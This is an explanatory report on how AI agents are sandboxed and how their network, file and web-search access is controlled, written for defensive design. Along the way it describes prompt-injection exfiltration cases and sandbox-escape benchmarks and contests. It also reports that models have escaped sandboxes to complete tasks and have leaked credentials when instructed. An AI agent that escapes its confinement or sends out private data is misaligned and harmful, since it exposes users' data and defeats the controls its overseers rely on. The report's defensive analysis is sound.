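# Default Sandboxing of AI Agents and Permissions for Web and Image Search

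## Background: agents, sandboxes and search tools

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their output until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary programs that edit files, search the web, retrieve pages or run commands in a shell, a text interface for operating a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition covers coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and general-purpose assistants that handle mail and calendars.

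The model chooses which commands to run and may choose badly, so developers run them in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network that an agent's code can reach. Usually, commands can write only in one folder, the workspace, and have no network access. Codex uses these settings by default on a user's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. Both products can still search the web when their sandboxed commands have no network access, because searches don't go through those commands.

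Suppose a company's purchasing department uses such an agent, and the agent's workspace holds a folder of confidential bids from suppliers of industrial pumps. A buyer asks the agent to search the web for the current market price and a photograph of each pump, and to put them beside the bids in a table. The agent needs access to the private folder and the open web at the same time. A supplier who learned a rival's bid could undercut it.

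### One turn of the loop

The harness is the program around the model. It carries out the model's tool calls and applies stored permission rules, which allow a call, refuse it or send it for approval. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, a description of the sandbox, the name of the current folder and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls before the model's final message.

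The purchasing agent might first request a shell command that prints the bids. The harness checks the request against its rules and runs the command in the sandbox, and the bids enter the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. Next, the model requests a search for the price of a particular pump. The query goes to a search service instead of the shell, and the results are added to the same context as the bids. The model may then open a seller's catalogue with a fetch tool, which retrieves the page at a given web address. Finally, it writes the table into the workspace and reports to the buyer.

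Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, and a conventional program acts on it. Designers can therefore check requests before the program acts, without relying on the model's judgment.

The context has no such point. Codex sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a web page the agent read an hour ago can still affect what it does now. Codex labels every item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the text should have. Pirch and colleagues found that all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context (OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant). They compare this to an operating system that fails to isolate its processes from one another.

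### Where each part runs

A sandbox around the shell covers the commands run there and any processes they start. Most other parts of an agent run outside that sandbox.

| Part | Where it runs | Inside the shell sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually the provider's servers | No |
| Harness of a local agent | The user's machine | No |
| Shell commands and their child processes | The user's machine | Yes |
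| Claude Code's file and fetch tools | Within the harness process | No |
| Web search and fetch in Anthropic's API | Anthropic's servers | No |
| Web search in Codex | OpenAI's API supplies it | No |
| Local add-on tools | Separate processes on the user's machine | No |

The add-on tools mostly come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex does not sandbox these tools, and Bolin notes that they must enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, a user's list of domains that sandboxed commands may contact does not limit the fetch tool, which is controlled by permission rules instead.

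One reason to treat the tools differently is that a shell command can run any program, whereas the built-in tools, as Anthropic points out, do not start arbitrary code. But even a tool with fixed code can carry any data the model puts into its arguments, including a search query.

Tools that run on the provider's servers are also harder for users to supervise. Anthropic's API can perform several searches for a single request, with the model reading results and searching again. The application decides whether to offer the tool, but it normally can't inspect each query before it is sent and instead receives a record of the calls after they have run.

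One remedy is to run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic tried this with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version kept the agent loop inside a virtual machine, and any failure while the machine started left the product unusable. The company then moved the loop out but kept code execution inside. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still controlled the files and network available to the agent's code. That reasoning covers only code, so a web tool that the loop calls from outside the machine needs its own control. A search that runs on a provider's servers also needs one, however much of the harness is sandboxed locally.

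### Who or what causes the harm

Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. Exfiltration is sending private data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can exfiltrate data without egress if the data leaves through a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they come from a careless or malicious user, a misbehaving model, or an outside attacker. The buyer might forget that the comparison table contains the bids and tell the purchasing agent to post the table somewhere public. The model might add a supplier's confidential price to a search query without being asked, because the detail seemed likely to improve the results. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task. It observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

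Outside attackers typically use prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in some content and wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, a seller's page could contain instructions addressed to any agent that opens it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named the problem after SQL injection, in which a database executes a visitor's input as part of the programmer's command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to produce embarrassing output. The victim of a prompt injection may be the user. Willison says the problem arises because instructions and content reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

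Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understates the problem. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency expects prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

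Models have still become much harder to fool. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive ones. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a later test from July 2026, in which Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against three newer Claude models. No attempt succeeded while a second model was reviewing their actions.

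That is a strong result, but it does not show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the 720 failed attempts were independent, the rate could be as high as about one in 240 at 95% confidence, and these attempts provide less information than that because they share 72 scenarios. Willison wants more outside confirmation before he accepts that the problem is solved.

Defences in the model can also fail when an attacker tricks the user into entering a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the loss, by keeping the credentials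 out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing traffic.

### Three ideas from computer security

Research on limiting what a program can access, regardless of anyone's intentions, long predates language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error to what the program can access. The paper also recommends fail-safe defaults, under which a system grants no access until a rule permits it. People quickly notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it tends to block legitimate access, but they may not notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions because it allows access that should have been blocked.

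Sandboxes that start with the network closed follow this advice, as do allowlists, which permit only listed destinations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes least privilege the basic guideline for agents and adds that permissions should lapse or shrink when a task ends. Strict least privilege would split the purchasing agent's job, because looking up a market price requires the name of the pump but not the bids.

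In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks the narrower question of how a customer can make sure that a borrowed program does not pass on the private data it needs to do its work. He points out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike poor work, which leaves evidence in the program's output.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough to confine it but is impractical. Lampson therefore proposes a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. This rule is hard to apply to a search tool, because the agent's user cannot confine the search service and must either trust it or withhold the data.

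Lampson also shows that a channel with a legitimate purpose can leak data. For example, the amount a service bills a customer can encode information about that customer's data. Suitably restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A free-text search query can carry far more information than a bill.

The third idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own system directory, where it stored usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose permission it was using for each action. Hardy's solution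 was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would use the user's token to write debugging output and its own to write statistics.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the condition for agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it uses its own permission, (agent, resource) ∈ *R*, to access a resource for a user who lacks permission, (user, resource) ∉ *R*. This happens, for instance, when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to list everyone's salary, and the agent does so.

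The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* extends the idea to outside text and describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The purchasing agent has the buyer's authority to read the bids. A seller does not, but text on the seller's page may direct the agent. Hardy's compiler could have kept its two tokens apart, whereas a model's context holds the buyer's request and the seller's words as parts of the same text.

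### Willison's three conditions

In a 2025 essay, Willison describes three abilities that together let an attacker use such confusion to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out through the external channel. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" and warns that people assemble it without noticing when they mix tools from different sources.

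A web tool can supply the last two conditions by itself. Pages and search results bring in text that strangers wrote, and outgoing requests send outsiders text that the model composed. This applies to search as well as to fetching. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that the search tool of agents in Notion, a workplace application, could be used to exfiltrate a customer's data. Willison suggested a short-term fix in which the tool would accept only search terms, not web addresses.

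The purchasing agent meets all three conditions as soon as someone connects it to the web. The bids are private data. The catalogues and photographs are untrusted content, since Willison counts images as well as text. Every query or page request could send data out. Closing the shell's network connection removes none of these conditions, because the agent can still reach the web through its web tools.

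The three conditions cover only theft by an outsider. A model could also leak a bid by putting it in a search query without being prompted by a hostile page, and a page with a false price could corrupt the buyer's table even if no data left the company.

Willison advises preventing theft by removing one of the conditions that allow it. He thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. The buyer's agent has to read strangers' pages to find market prices, and it has to read the bids to compare them with those prices. The practical choice is therefore to restrict what the web tools may send, and to whom.

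## How agents are confined to their own files and processes

The sandbox around shell commands is meant to stop an agent from running a script that reads any file on the computer and sends it anywhere. If an agent could do that, limits on its web tools would achieve little. The sandbox also protects the rest of the machine from mistakes, such as a clean-up command that deletes the wrong folder.

### What happens when a command runs

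Suppose the purchasing agent's model requests a command that runs a short Python script to gather the bids into one spreadsheet. The harness uses its settings to determine which folders the command may read, which it may change and whether it may use the network, then has the operating system start the command under those limits. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces them as it handles each request to open a file or start a program. If the script tries to save the spreadsheet in another department's folder, the kernel blocks the write and returns an error.

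The same limits apply to any program the script starts. According to OpenAI, the constraints on a Codex command also apply to all its descendant processes. Otherwise, a command could escape them by launching another program.

An alternative to a sandbox is to block dangerous commands by matching their text. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, points out that a rule against Git commands won't stop an agent that is trying to change a project's Git folder, because other programs can make the same change. A sandbox makes the folder read-only regardless of the command.

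When a sandboxed command fails, the harness returns the error to the model. In Claude Code, the model may then ask to retry the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person, a reviewer model or a stored permission rule approves or denies the request. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a command also approves the unsandboxed retry. A user who allowed a tool only to avoid repeated prompts may also have let it run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries.

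### Sandboxes built into the operating system

On Linux, Codex, Claude Code and Zed all use bubblewrap, a program that relies on a kernel feature called namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree or the network. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree and adds folders to it. In Zed's simplest example, it adds the computer's whole file tree as read-only, because otherwise the command couldn't find the program it needs to run. The harness then adds the workspace as a writable folder.

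Codex on Linux applies its rules from the broadest path to the narrowest, so a narrower rule can override a broader one (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Split Permissions*). For example, a user can make a project writable, block access to a subfolder of secrets, and allow read access to a folder of public keys inside that subfolder. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, when two rules name the same path, a denial takes priority over write access, and write access takes priority over read access.

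Codex adds seccomp, a kernel filter that limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) a process may make. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, the local channels through which programs on one machine communicate. Without this filter, a confined command could use a socket to get a program with more permissions to act for it, another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, effectively has access to the whole host.

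macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. It doesn't construct a separate file tree. The command sees the real one, and the kernel checks each operation against a profile that the harness supplied. Files are only part of that profile. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists the system services that a command cannot contact, including those that could start programs outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or capture audio.

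The two systems also differ in when they apply a prohibition. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the company's open-source sandbox runtime, which can wrap any program in bubblewrap or Seatbelt. On macOS, the runtime applies its prohibitions when a program tries to write, so they cover a repository the agent creates mid-session. On Linux, the list of prohibitions is fixed at launch and doesn't cover anything that appears later.

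Windows has no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built its own. InfoQ (2026) describes two versions. The simpler one creates an artificial Windows identity and gives it write access only to the workspace and other listed folders. The other, which needs administrator rights during setup, creates separate local accounts, runs commands under them, and uses firewall rules to control their network access. Claude Code and Zed have no sandbox for native Windows commands, so they rely on bubblewrap inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

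All these sandboxes share the host's kernel, and most leave nearly all of its files readable. They also depend on the machine being set up correctly. Ubuntu, for example, restricts the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, because attackers have abused them, and some users have to install an exception. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning in the tool's output. Running commands unsandboxed in this case is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Claude Code can be set to exit instead, which Anthropic suggests for organisations that require the sandbox.

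### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own file tree and process list, and usually its own copy of the Linux software it needs, but it shares the host's kernel. A flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts the container can therefore expose the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites one such flaw, since patched, in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files.

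Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, which places models in containers with deliberate faults, such as excessive privileges or a vulnerable kernel. Capable models found these faults themselves and exploited them. Because the faults were deliberate, the result shows what a model can do in a badly configured container but doesn't measure how often real containers are that weak.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts an extra layer between the container and the host. It handles most system calls in an ordinary program of its own, so code in the container has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers on its own infrastructure. Each session has a temporary file system, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The company's main concern there was to protect its own servers, and to protect customers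 from one another.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, file system and process list. It runs under a hypervisor, the software that divides a computer's hardware between virtual machines. Code that takes full control of a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host computer. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's desktop and shares with it only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in the design, two of which are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if the agent gained administrator rights inside it.

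Docker Sandboxes runs the agent inside a virtual machine, where it can install packages and run its own containers from the start, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. This is convenient for programming, and deleting the sandbox removes whatever the agent installed.

Virtual machines take longer to start than sandboxes built into the operating system, but Anthropic chose one for Cowork mainly because its expected users need a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. A developer can usually judge whether a shell command looks dangerous, but an office worker in a purchasing department probably can't.

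Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, and that the failures came from software it wrote around them. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants had to cross a security boundary in a coding agent through ordinary use, with the agent's protections switched on. Rashidi reports that one entry succeeded against Codex and two against Cursor, another coding tool. Several other attempts on Codex and Claude Code used flaws the companies already knew about.

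### Current defaults

The table lists the defaults in the companies' documentation in late 2026. "Protected" means sandboxed code can't change the item, even if it is in a writable folder.

| Product | Boundary | Code can read | Code can write | Protected | On at first launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine | Operating-system sandbox | Local files, unless a rule denies them | Workspace and temporary folders, or nothing in read-only mode | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders | Yes |
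| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox around shell commands | Nearly the whole computer | Working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Its own settings and extensions, shell startup files, editor settings, Git hooks and configuration | No |
| claude.ai code execution | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the session | Files in the session | Everything on the user's machine | Yes |
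| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Selected folder and `.claude` folder | Depends on the mode set for each shared folder | Everything else on the host | Yes |
| Zed | Operating-system sandbox around terminal commands | Most files | Open project folders and temporary files | All Git metadata | Yes, since version 1.14 |
| Docker Sandboxes | Virtual machine | Shared workspace, shared skills and the machine's own files | Shared workspace and the machine's own files | Shared skills and the rest of the host | Yes, for agents started through it |

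By default, Codex recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for others, presumably because version control makes unwanted changes easy to undo. A purchasing department probably doesn't keep its bids in Git, so the buyer's agent would have to ask before saving its table unless the buyer had given it write access.

The operating-system sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the user's saved passwords and access keys as well as the files it is working on, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Users can deny access to particular files, or block reading outside the working folders with a single setting. Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, let users limit reading to the workspace and the system files that common tools need. Cowork doesn't need a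 list of credential files to block, because its virtual machine never receives files from outside the working folders.

None of these defaults protects the buyer's own documents inside a writable workspace. An agent that misunderstands an instruction could overwrite every bid without leaving its sandbox. Cowork partly addresses this with a mode in which code can read and write files in a shared folder but can't delete them. Rashidi describes a more ambitious proposal, a file system called YoloFS. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so the agent or the user can correct a mistake.

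### Files that other programs will run

Some files in a workspace contain instructions for other programs. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically on events such as a user saving a set of changes. If an agent can write a hook, its code will later run in the user's terminal, outside the sandbox and with the user's full access. Editor settings and shell startup files pose the same risk. So do the agent's own settings, which a sandboxed command could change to give itself more permissions.

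Codex, Claude Code and Zed therefore make such files read-only. Codex and Zed protect the entire Git folder, and Zed won't make it writable for a sandboxed command even with the user's approval. Claude Code protects the hooks and configuration but leaves most of the folder writable so that an agent can record its changes in Git. To exempt one protected path, Claude Code users have to turn off all the sandbox's file restrictions. The protection sometimes interferes with legitimate work, for instance when Git needs to replace a protected file while merging changes.

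Docker runs the agent in a virtual machine that isolates its kernel from the host's, but the agent can still change anything in the shared folder, including Git hooks. Code it puts there could run on the host the next time the user works with the project. Against this kind of attack, a virtual machine with a fully writable folder can give less protection than a lighter sandbox that blocks changes to the hooks.

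A list of protected paths will always have gaps, because an agent that writes software has to edit files that someone will later run. Zed gives build scripts and language servers as examples. Language servers are helper programs that may run a project's code while checking it for errors. Zed's advice includes reviewing changes before committing them and turning off language servers that run project code. Users can also build and test the project in the agent's container or virtual machine, so that the project's code never runs on the host.

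### What the shell sandbox leaves out

An agent can often reach the same file by two routes. According to a University of Vermont guide, a control on Claude Code's built-in file tools does not automatically cover its shell commands, or vice versa. For example, if a user sets the sandbox to hide a folder of old contracts, shell commands can't read it, but the built-in reading tool still can unless the user also adds a permission rule.

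Claude Code also has its own hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. They run with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, language servers and several small helpers. Zed's sandbox covers terminal commands and the fetch tool, but not the tool that edits files.

Users can cover these parts by running all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. However, Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, and a session that can write there could add a hook that runs unsandboxed at the next launch. Anthropic tells users to deny writing to the specific paths from which Claude Code loads such settings. A narrower option is to confine one server at a time. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example that applies the Codex sandbox to an MCP server.

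By contrast, the three prototypes in Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) leave the harness on the user's machine but run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and hosts that the user allows. The same sandbox can serve several products, so its protection doesn't depend on each vendor's defaults.

Moving components outside the virtual machine has a drawback, as Cowork's history shows. When Anthropic kept Cowork's whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, no outside program had the authority to let a command escape. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can get it to run a command unsandboxed. Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop outside so that Cowork would still work if the virtual machine failed to start. After that, the architecture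 alone no longer guaranteed that commands couldn't escape.

Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit and could break when it updated. Some could not work there at all because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit. If the buyer adds a local server that looks up past orders, it runs outside the virtual machine, and its safety depends on its developer's code.

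### Settings that took effect before the user trusted the folder

Teams often store an agent's settings in the project folder so that everyone uses the same ones. Anyone who downloads the project also gets settings that someone else wrote. Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a new folder, but it used to read some of the folder's settings before asking. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

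Rashidi found two flaws of this kind in the US government's vulnerability database. One let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. The other could leak private data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. The shell sandbox would not have contained a hook that ran this way, because hooks run outside it.

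Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or acts on a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

Much still depends on whether the user trusts a project. No project can switch off Claude Code's file restrictions, but a trusted project's settings can name commands to run outside the sandbox. An organisation can prevent this by making the sandbox compulsory, so that Claude Code ignores any project settings that would loosen it. Codex may start a session in read-only mode if the user has not yet trusted the folder.

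### Keeping agents and their credentials apart

Many products run several agents at once, and how the user starts them determines whether a boundary separates them. Claude Code's main agent can delegate parts of a task to subagents, which run in the same process and use the same sandbox settings. If the buyer's agent has a subagent read sellers' catalogues, the subagent's commands can still read the bids. To prevent this, the buyer would have to run the catalogue work in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the bids.

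Separate sandboxes can still share files. Docker blocks direct network communication between its sandboxes, but by default those running supported agents can read a shared store of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. If a user also lets one sandbox write to the store, a compromised agent in that sandbox could change the instructions that agents in the others load.

Zed found a similar weakness in shared workspaces. Just after the user approves one agent's request to write to a folder, another agent could change where that folder's name leads. The user would have seen the correct name, but the permission would apply somewhere else. Zed's sandbox refuses to run the command if this happens. On Linux, it keeps a reference to the folder the user approved instead of looking the name up again. It can't guarantee this protection for files on a Windows drive that it reaches through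 WSL, although Zed found no way to exploit the gap in its own tests.

If a malicious instruction gets into the notes, project instructions or working files that an agent keeps between sessions, the agent will read it again every time it starts, long after the page that supplied it is gone. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more of these files. A fresh container for each session removes the risk only if nothing the agent wrote carries over.

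Agents also need credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, to use other services. Anything inside the sandbox is available to code that runs there, so several products keep the real credential outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how this works for Git in cloud sessions of Claude Code:

1. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy, a program through which all Git traffic passes.
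2. The proxy checks that credential and the requested operation, including whether the agent is sending changes to the permitted branch of the project.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Docker's proxy likewise adds credentials to web requests after they leave the sandbox. Claude Code can give local commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, and its proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to approved hosts. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

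These arrangements prevent an agent from copying a credential and sending it elsewhere, but an agent with access to the proxy can still use the account during the session. Checks like the one on the Git branch limit what it can do with the account. Cowork also gives each virtual machine its own token, with fewer permissions than the user's login. If a session goes wrong, the company can revoke that token without signing the user out.

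Most of these credentials last for a whole session, which may include many tasks. Rashidi's survey includes PORTICO, a research system that issues permissions for a single subtask and withdraws them when that subtask ends. A similar system could remove the purchasing agent's access to the bids as soon as it had extracted the pump names, before it began to search the web.

### What security monitoring can no longer see

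Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic's customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The agent ran inside a virtual machine, which appeared on the host as a single hypervisor process, and the software couldn't inspect anything inside it.

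As a remedy, Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. OpenAI uses logs from Codex in its own security work, including records of how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts the user. Companies can send these logs to their central monitoring systems. However, a log of tool calls is less complete than direct observation because it may record that an agent ran a script but not everything the script did.

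Even a complete log may not reveal data theft. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this slows the agent and will miss some attacks.

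## How network access is closed and selectively opened

File limits and network limits depend on each other. The purchasing agent has to read the bids, so no file rule can keep them from its scripts. If those scripts could also connect to any address, one bad instruction would be enough to send the bids out. Closing the network is also not enough if the agent can write anywhere on the disk, because a script with no connection could edit the user's shell startup file, which later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

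A Unix socket can let a confined command use another program's permissions and internet connection. The network controls in OpenAI's Codex therefore include a separate allowlist for sockets, which is empty until the user adds to it.

Codex and Claude Code's sandbox both block network access by default, which causes a lot of ordinary work to fail. Programmers need to download packages, and the purchasing agent may need today's exchange rates to compare foreign bids. The problem is how to open the network to one destination without opening it to all of them.

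### The route of a request

Suppose the agent writes a script that downloads exchange rates from a central bank's website and converts every bid into one currency. With selective access switched on, the request goes through four steps:

1. The script finds no direct connection to the internet. On Linux, for example, the sandbox can place it in a network namespace that has no link to the outside.
2. The script sends its request to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for other programs.
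3. The proxy compares the name of the bank's site with a list of domain rules.
4. If a rule allows the site, the proxy connects and passes data in both directions. If a rule forbids it, the proxy refuses and the script gets an error. If no rule mentions the site, the proxy also refuses, unless the harness is set up to ask a person or a reviewer model first.

The first step prevents programs from bypassing the others. On an ordinary computer, a program that ignores a proxy can connect directly, but inside the sandbox it has no other way out, so its connection fails. Codex applies its domain rules to every script and subprocess that a command starts, for the same reason it applies its file rules to them.

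Codex's proxy also accepts SOCKS5, a protocol that can carry traffic other than web requests. If a company already sends its traffic through its own proxy, Codex's proxy can by default forward requests to that proxy, so the company's existing filters still apply.

Codex's search tool doesn't take this route. It has its own setting and by default answers from a stored index.

### Two settings that are easy to confuse

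In Codex, one setting controls whether commands can use the network, and another starts a proxy that filters their traffic. Both are off by default. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands direct, unrestricted access to the internet, while turning on the proxy alone changes nothing because there is no traffic to filter.

The second combination is an easy mistake. A buyer who wants exchange rates could turn on network access, see the script work, and never learn that the proxy exists. The script could then read the bids and send them anywhere.

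The proxy has the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended because it permits no outside destination until the user adds a rule. The network setting lacks such a default because turning on the network doesn't also start the proxy. It would be safer if it did, with unrestricted access as a separate choice. Administrators can get close to this through managed settings, which start the proxy whatever the user has chosen but can't open a network that the sandbox keeps closed.

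### Which sites a rule covers

Codex's rules match the names of hosts, the machines that answer requests on the internet. A rule can name one host exactly or use a wildcard. The two kinds of wildcard for a domain differ by a single asterisk, and the difference is whether they include the domain's own name:

| Rule | Covers `example.com`? | Covers `api.example.com`? | Covers other public sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
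| `example.com` | Yes | No | No |
| `*.example.com` | No | Yes | No |
| `**.example.com` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `*` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A lone asterisk works only in a rule that allows access, where it opens everything public except what the user has forbidden. OpenAI advises users to treat this rule as broad network access and to prefer narrower ones.

When two network rules conflict, the denial always wins. If a user allows `**.example.com` and denies `uploads.example.com`, the agent can reach every part of the site except the upload host. If the user instead denies the whole domain and allows one host within it, that host stays blocked. Administrators can therefore add a denial without first checking for permissions that might override it. Codex's file rules on Linux work differently, since a narrow permission can reopen part of a folder that a broader rule has closed.

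In a description of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) published a sample of its network policy. The sample allows a Microsoft login host and `*.openai.com`, and denies pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar domains need approval, so the explicit denial blocks a site that someone might otherwise approve in a hurry. It would be redundant under a plain allowlist, which refuses all unlisted sites.

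### Private addresses and DNS rebinding

Besides the internet, an office computer can usually reach services on other machines in the office network and, through loopback addresses, services running on itself. These services often have weak protection because their owners assume that only trusted people can connect. The purchasing department's order database, for instance, might answer any request from inside the building, including one from an agent's script running on the buyer's computer.

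Codex's proxy therefore blocks loopback, private and link-local addresses by default (link-local addresses work only between machines on the same part of a network). To allow one, the user has to list the exact address, or `localhost`, the usual name for the computer itself. A wildcard, even a lone asterisk, doesn't unblock these addresses.

A broader setting opens local and private addresses together. OpenAI tells users to turn it on only if they want that wider access. Its own sample policy turns it on so that Codex can interact with `localhost`, although judging by the documentation, a single rule for `localhost` would be narrower.

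Checking names isn't enough to enforce this. Before a program connects to a site, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numerical address, and whoever controls the name can make that answer a private address. Codex therefore looks up each name before allowing it. If the result is a private address, the proxy blocks the request even when the name is on the allowlist. It also blocks the request if the lookup fails or takes too long.

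The remaining gap is DNS rebinding, in which a name points to a public address when the proxy checks it and to a private one moments later, when the proxy connects. OpenAI describes its check as a best effort that reduces this risk without removing it. A complete fix would pin the address, so that the proxy connects only to the address it just checked and doesn't look up the name again. Where hostile DNS is a realistic threat, OpenAI recommends adding a control at a lower layer, such as a firewall, which filters traffic by its actual destination address, whatever the name points to.

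The risk depends on the allowlist, because only someone who controls the DNS records of a permitted name can exploit this gap. If the list names only a central bank's domain, an attack is unlikely, but if it includes a lone asterisk, which permits every domain, anyone who owns a domain could carry one out.

### Doing the downloads first

Codex's cloud service runs tasks in containers that OpenAI manages. It reduces the need for exceptions by dividing each task into two phases. During setup, the container has network access and the user's stored secrets, and it can install the software the user specified. The agent then starts work without the secrets, and without network access unless the user has enabled it for that environment, either for the full internet or for a list of domains.

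By default, the design keeps Willison's three conditions from occurring together. During setup, secrets and a network connection are available, but no model is yet reading strangers' text and deciding how to act on it. By the time the model starts reading, the secrets have been removed and commands have no network access. The user's code, which may be private, is still in the container, and removing the secrets does not protect it if the user gives the agent phase internet access.

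Setup is still risky. Installing a package often runs code its author supplied, and a malicious package would run while both the network and the secrets were available. The two phases protect against a misled agent, but they don't make the installed software trustworthy.

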